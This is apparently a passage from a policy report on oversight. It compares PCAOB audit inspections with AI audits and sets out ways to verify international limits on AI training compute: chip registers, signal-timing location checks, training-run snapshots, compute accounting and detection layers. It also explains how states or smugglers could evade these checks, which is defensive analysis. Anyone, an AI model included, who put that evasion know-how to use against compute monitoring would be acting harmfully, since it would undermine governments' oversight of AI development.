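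Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. Audited companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most of the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, read the working papers and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign the audit report.

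Inspectors often find that auditors haven't done enough work to know whether a company's accounts are right. They found at least one such failure in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms in the United States, the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures overstate the problem in audits generally, because the inspectors choose many of the audits for being risky. A failure also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

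Financial auditors have detailed standards, professional examinations and many decades of practice, and they can be fined or lose their registration. If they still fall short this often, AI auditors with none of these safeguards probably will too. Readers would have little chance of noticing, because a careless audit can report the same reassuring conclusion as a careful one.

Supervision of auditors can be undermined or come too late. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and had then altered the working papers. Some of the information came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers from working for public companies, but only after its deliberate failures had affected more than 1,500 filings.

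Still, without the inspections nobody would know the failure rate, and the firms would have less reason to reduce it. An equivalent supervisor for AI audits would need to read the auditors' working papers, including everything the AI company had redacted from the public report. OpenAI and Anthropic now decide by contract who may see that material, so the supervisor would probably need a law giving it access.

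## AI chips and training runs: checking an international limit

Governments might one day agree to limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. Researchers have worked out how inspectors could check such a limit, mostly by keeping track of the specialised chips that do the training. Some of the same tools could help the United States stop smugglers from taking its best chips to China, and Congress is close to passing a law that would require a way to check where exported chips are. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder, and engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment needed.

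### Why inspectors would start with chips

Anyone with access to an AI model can copy it, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects with serial numbers, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

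Training a very large model also takes a great many chips. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, but only about 4 × 10^14 of them are useful in a real training run. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

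Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the whole run would need about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes.

Nuclear inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb. The equivalent for an AI training run would be 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer could do the same run with 16,000 chips in 180 days, or with about 13,000 newer chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, in 90 days. An agreement would therefore have to count computing capacity as well as the number of chips.

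### What a chip register would hold

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes a central register with an entry for each chip. The entry might give the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and where it is used. Owners would have to report when they sold or moved a chip, and prove that they had destroyed any they scrapped.

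Officials could compare the owners' entries with the manufacturers' sales records. If Nvidia's records showed that a company had bought 10,000 chips and the company had registered 9,000, officials could ask about the other 1,000.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that governments could start immediately if the countries concerned let inspectors in. But the world has millions of AI chips, and visiting them all regularly would take a large staff, so several researchers want chips to transmit proof of their location.

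### Checking a location by timing a signal

A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way. In that time, light covers 1,500 km in a vacuum and about 1,000 km in glass fibre, so the chip must be within 1,500 km and is probably within 1,000 km.

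A smuggler can delay the reply, but that makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the smuggler would need an unusually fast connection or would have to steal the chip's key and answer from somewhere else. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near where it should be, but poor at finding a missing chip, because the new owner may never connect it to the landmarks.

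IAPS illustrates this with measured signal times to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a chip there within 933 km of Osaka at the speed of light in fibre. No part of China is that close. From Shanghai the signal took 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could have been up to 4,848 km away. Officials would know that the second chip had failed the check for being in Japan, but not that it was in China.

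The result for Tokyo depends on the assumption that the signal travelled through fibre. IAPS suggests that officials could use the speed of light in a vacuum if they worried about faster connections. The test would then show only that the chip was within 1,400 km of Osaka, which would not rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km away. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, because the signal would return much sooner.

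IAPS thinks that a few dozen landmarks would cover the whole world and that setting up and running the system for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Existing chips have security modules that could probably do the signing after a software update. But the method fails if someone extracts a chip's key, as researchers did with Intel and AMD processors in the TEE.fail attack. IAPS expects that skilled and determined adversaries could get around the checks, and compares the system to an email spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

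CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares signal timing with other methods, such as video inspections and having owners send in chips for examination. It concludes that signal timing is the best remote method if inspectors visit sites to follow up suspicious results. The report calls the price "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

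### The evidence on smuggling

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, Russia and some other countries. CSET calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, but says nobody knows how many. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites two large cases. The *New York Times* found a market vendor arranging a shipment to Shenzhen worth more than $100 million, and Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had passed more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia within six months.

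If those 8,000 chips were as fast as H100s, one organisation using all of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a year. A single smuggling route could therefore matter for an international limit as well as for export controls.

American prosecutors are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped divert them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

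Reporters and investigators uncovered these cases. US export control officials have no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after its first export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers. US authorities have tried to find out by hiding tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose one smuggling route, but officials first have to guess which shipment to put it in.

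Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has very limited resources. Location checks would help it decide which customers to visit, but they would produce false alarms. If the checks wrongly flagged 0.5% of a million chips, officials would have 5,000 to investigate, although many might be in the same buildings.

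A chip in a permitted country can still be used by a prohibited customer, because customers can rent chips over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Governments therefore also need rules for cloud companies, such as a duty to check who their customers are. But a chip's location is still useful evidence when the suspected offence is moving the chip.

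### The bill before Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The Business Times reported on 9 December 2026 that the House of Representatives' final version of the annual defence bill included the act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

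President Donald Trump's government has opposed some export controls, but a Brookings researcher told Marketplace that Trump would find the defence bill hard to veto because it also contains military spending he wants (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

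The bill would accept signal timing, inspections of data centres or written assurances from companies. A company's assurance that its chips are where they should be is only another declaration, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on which of these methods the Commerce Department chooses.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, as Rehman (2026) points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as factories could in Gujarat. Rehman also thinks the deadline for equipping chips, one year after the bill becomes law, is too long. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that officials could put in place in about a year, which suggests that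 the deadline is realistic but that officials have little reason to take longer.

### Nvidia checks its own customers

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. Introduced in 2025, it uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. By then it covered more than 100,000 chips.

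This is the largest practical test of remote location checks so far, and it weakens the industry's claim that they may not be feasible. But Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, so the software covers only a small share of them. Nvidia also hasn't published how often the software gets a location wrong or how well it resists tampering, which outsiders would need to know before relying on it.

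Nvidia has a conflict of interest too, because it would be reporting on its own customers. CSET recommends that a government-certified third party run the landmarks and receive the results, and that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could say that the chip was no longer its responsibility.

### Shavit's plan for checking a training run

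Knowing where a chip is doesn't tell inspectors what it is doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether anyone had used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla was a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) The plan works in five steps:

1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.
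2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip can store a hash, or short fingerprint, instead of the weights themselves.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and retrieve their snapshots. The developer has to show which recorded run each snapshot came from.
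5. A verifier takes one of the saved copies, repeats the next part of the training and checks that the result matches the next copy.

A developer that hid a training run would have snapshots on its chips that match nothing in its records. It could invent a record to fit them, but each stage of training starts from the result of the one before, so an invented record would probably fail when the verifier reran part of the training it describes.

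Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in an undeclared run and the inspectors check n chips at random, they find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of a country's chips were used in a training run, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them by checking 230 chips. At that share, the number of checks is about the same whether the country has 300,000 chips or three million. But in a country with ten million chips, the 32,000 needed for a run would be only 0.32% of the total, and inspectors would need to check about 720 for the same chance.

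Repeating parts of the training takes more work. Suppose the verifier divides a run of 10^26 operations into 10,000 parts and repeats 230 of them. If 1% of the parts are false, the verifier has a 90% chance of finding at least one. This takes 2.3% of the original computing, which 1,000 chips would need about 67 days to do, so a verifier would need a small data centre of its own.

When a verifier repeats part of a training run, the result won't match the original exactly. Chips working in parallel can add up the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the small differences grow as training continues. The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a dishonest developer might try to hide something within that margin. Shavit's plan depends on a new version of an existing technique for proving how a model was trained, and leaves several such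 problems open for further research.

The plan leaves consumer devices alone and aims to keep developers' models, data and settings private. It depends on manufacturers making chips whose built-in software owners can't alter.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could also check how a data centre has used its chips, a method Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a list of the work each chip has done, and the inspectors verify it. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

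A site with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 80% of them, the remaining 21.6 million are enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations, well below a limit of 10^26. But if the same share went unexplained for a whole year, the total would reach about 1.2 × 10^26, and a violator could train a forbidden model in the gaps between declared jobs. To prevent this, inspectors would have to carry unexplained hours over from one period to the next and account for a larger share of all chip-hours.

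The calculation also assumes that a hidden run would use the chips no more efficiently than a normal one. If skilled engineers got 6 × 10^14 useful operations a second out of each chip instead of 4 × 10^14, the unexplained hours would allow 50% more training.

Another approach is to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips closely together in groups of, for example, 128, while tightly limiting the data that can enter or leave each group. The chips could still run a chatbot, since its answers take up very little data, but they would be hard to use for training one model across many groups, which requires the groups to keep exchanging large updates.

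For a model with 500 billion parameters, one uncompressed update would be about a terabyte. A group of 128 chips might generate 50,000 tokens of text a second, or about 200 kilobytes. At that speed, sending a single update would take almost two months, and training requires many thousands of updates. A violator could compress the updates, but would have to shrink them enormously. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, although inspectors would still have to check that nobody had added a faster connection.

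### Six ways to catch a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence, or "layers", meant to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, even if a government is trying to hide it. The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Inspectors have to trust the chip's design and manufacturer |
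| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and check that it fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much computing took place and compare it with the declared work | They need a trusted data centre to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
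| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

If a government alters its chips to leave a forbidden training run out of their records, a network tap might still pick up data that doesn't match any declared work. A power meter might also show that chips were busy when they were recorded as idle. The project would also need engineers, and one of them might reveal it.

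If each of the six methods had only a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would detect it. These figures are invented, and real failures would often happen together. A government that controls its press and punishes informers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and an owner who can secretly open the servers may be able to interfere with both the chips and the sensors. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but an actual agreement would need evidence of how independent they are.

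Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology and weapons inspectors already use both. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, defectors revealed more about the biological weapons programmes than those countries' declarations had. But an inspectorate can't rely on defectors coming forward, and Baker and colleagues don't know how effective these methods would be for AI.

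The technical layers need much more work. When Baker and colleagues wrote, engineers still had to design or build some of the equipment, including suitable network taps, tamper-proof cases for servers, and small data centres that rival governments could guard together. Researchers also needed a reliable way to tell from a chip's data traffic whether it had done only the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that without substantial progress on these problems, a government could probably get around the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors.

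Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips, which they thought a team could design and test in under two years. They also argued that inspectors with enough access could often do without these methods. A government that let inspectors live at its data centres, read the code and question the staff could offer strong evidence of compliance now. Few governments would accept that, so the technology is useful mainly because it could make inspections less intrusive.

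### Finding undeclared data centres

All these checks take place at sites that inspectors know about. A government might evade them by training a model at a secret site, just as Iraq did much of its nuclear weapons work outside the buildings that inspectors visited.

A site with 32,000 chips would be hard to conceal completely, because it would draw 45 megawatts of power and release as much heat. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment, but factories and ordinary data centres can use just as much electricity, so a photograph could only suggest where to look. Because satellite images and public information are less reliable than the six layers, Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements.

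The chips also don't need to be in one place. If a government divided them among 20 sites, each would use a little over two megawatts, no more than a large hospital might. Training a model across distant sites is less efficient, but engineers are getting better at it. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. This is one reason the two researchers prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

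The best evidence of a hidden site may be a gap in the accounts:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed.

Suppose factories have made 5 million chips, and inspectors have located 4.85 million and confirmed that another 50,000 were destroyed. The missing 100,000 are 2% of the total, but they would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Some might be in a warehouse or have gone to a scrapyard without paperwork. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at reprocessing plants.

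A new register of AI chips would start out incomplete, because companies have resold or moved many chips since they left the factory. Chinese companies, including Huawei, also design AI chips that Chinese factories make, so inspectors would need access to those factories as well as the records of Nvidia and TSMC.

### Older chips and cheaper training

Chips already in use lack some of the security features these plans need. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching network taps and sensors to them, or replacing those that can't be secured. Older chips are also slower, so finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take roughly 100,000 Nvidia A100s, which came out in 2020. The security problem should shrink as existing chips wear out, but for several years an agreement would have to rely more on visits and seals.

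A more lasting problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 4,000 in three years and 1,000 in five. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

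Governments could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch more and more ordinary businesses. Eventually a dangerous model might need so few chips that nobody could monitor them all. A limit could still delay such models and give governments time to prepare. The strongest models at any given time would probably still need a great deal of computing, because developers can use the same efficiency improvements to make their largest models better.

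In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work resembles ordinary use. Limits on the data passing between groups of chips would therefore do less to prevent reinforcement learning than to prevent initial training. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on initial training but accept that an agreement may later have to cover other training and the use of finished models.

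### Protecting secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that a government will refuse arms control inspections that reveal too much, even if it wants the agreement. The same argument applies to AI. An inspector who could copy a model's weights would have the AI company's most valuable asset, and governments would be even less willing to reveal the military and intelligence work they do with AI chips.

The technical plans are designed to reveal as little as possible. Signal timing gives only a chip's approximate location. A hash lets an inspector confirm that a snapshot matches a record without seeing the weights, and a jointly guarded data centre could repeat part of a training run and release only the result. A government could also leave small military computers out of the agreement, but a violator could use any exemption to hide chips.

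These protections work only if both sides trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips contained a backdoor, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that it did. China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust a monitoring device made only in the other country. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine each design, and they call for public designs and ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its plans. Researchers still have to work out how to check the finished chips reliably.

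Some proposals would also let officials slow a chip or switch it off if it is in the wrong place. Officials could then enforce the register immediately, but whoever controls the switch could also disable chips used by another country's hospitals, companies or armed forces. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. An agreement would be easier to accept if it kept monitoring separate from the power to turn chips off.

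### Who would punish a great power

The United States and China have the largest AI industries, and both have a veto in the UN Security Council. If inspectors caught either country training a forbidden model, that country could block UN sanctions.

If one state cheated, the other could still end the agreement and resume its own training. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the threat of losing the agreement deters both states from cheating, provided that each values the other's restraint and violations are discovered early. The threat would fail if a single secret training run gave the violator an advantage that its rival could never overcome.

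The frequency of inspections affects whether inspectors can catch a training run before it ends. If they examined random chips once a year, a 90-day run could begin and end between two visits, and the developer could already be using the model by the time inspectors found the evidence. Reliable monthly checks would detect the run with at least two months of training left, so the rival government could demand that it stop before the model was finished.

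Countries that supply chips could also penalize a violator by no longer selling it new chips, spare parts and manufacturing equipment. This would hurt China more than the United States today, but less as China's own chip industry improved. Smaller countries that depend on imported chips would have the most to lose, so an agreement might be easier to enforce against them than against China and the United States, its main subjects.

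### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

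Independent checks could mean anything from a company hiring an evaluator to foreign inspectors entering a data centre. A promise to keep humans in control is also too vague for an inspector to test. Governments could make it more specific by declaring where their largest data centres are, how many chips each one holds and which training runs exceed an agreed size. Before anyone agreed to a limit, a group of willing countries could try this at a few civilian sites to learn how accurate the counts and location checks are.

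The G20 is a promising place to start because the United States and China both belong to it, as do Japan and South Korea, which supply important materials and parts for AI chips. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, is represented through the EU. But Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips a register would have to count, belongs to neither the G20 nor the UN.
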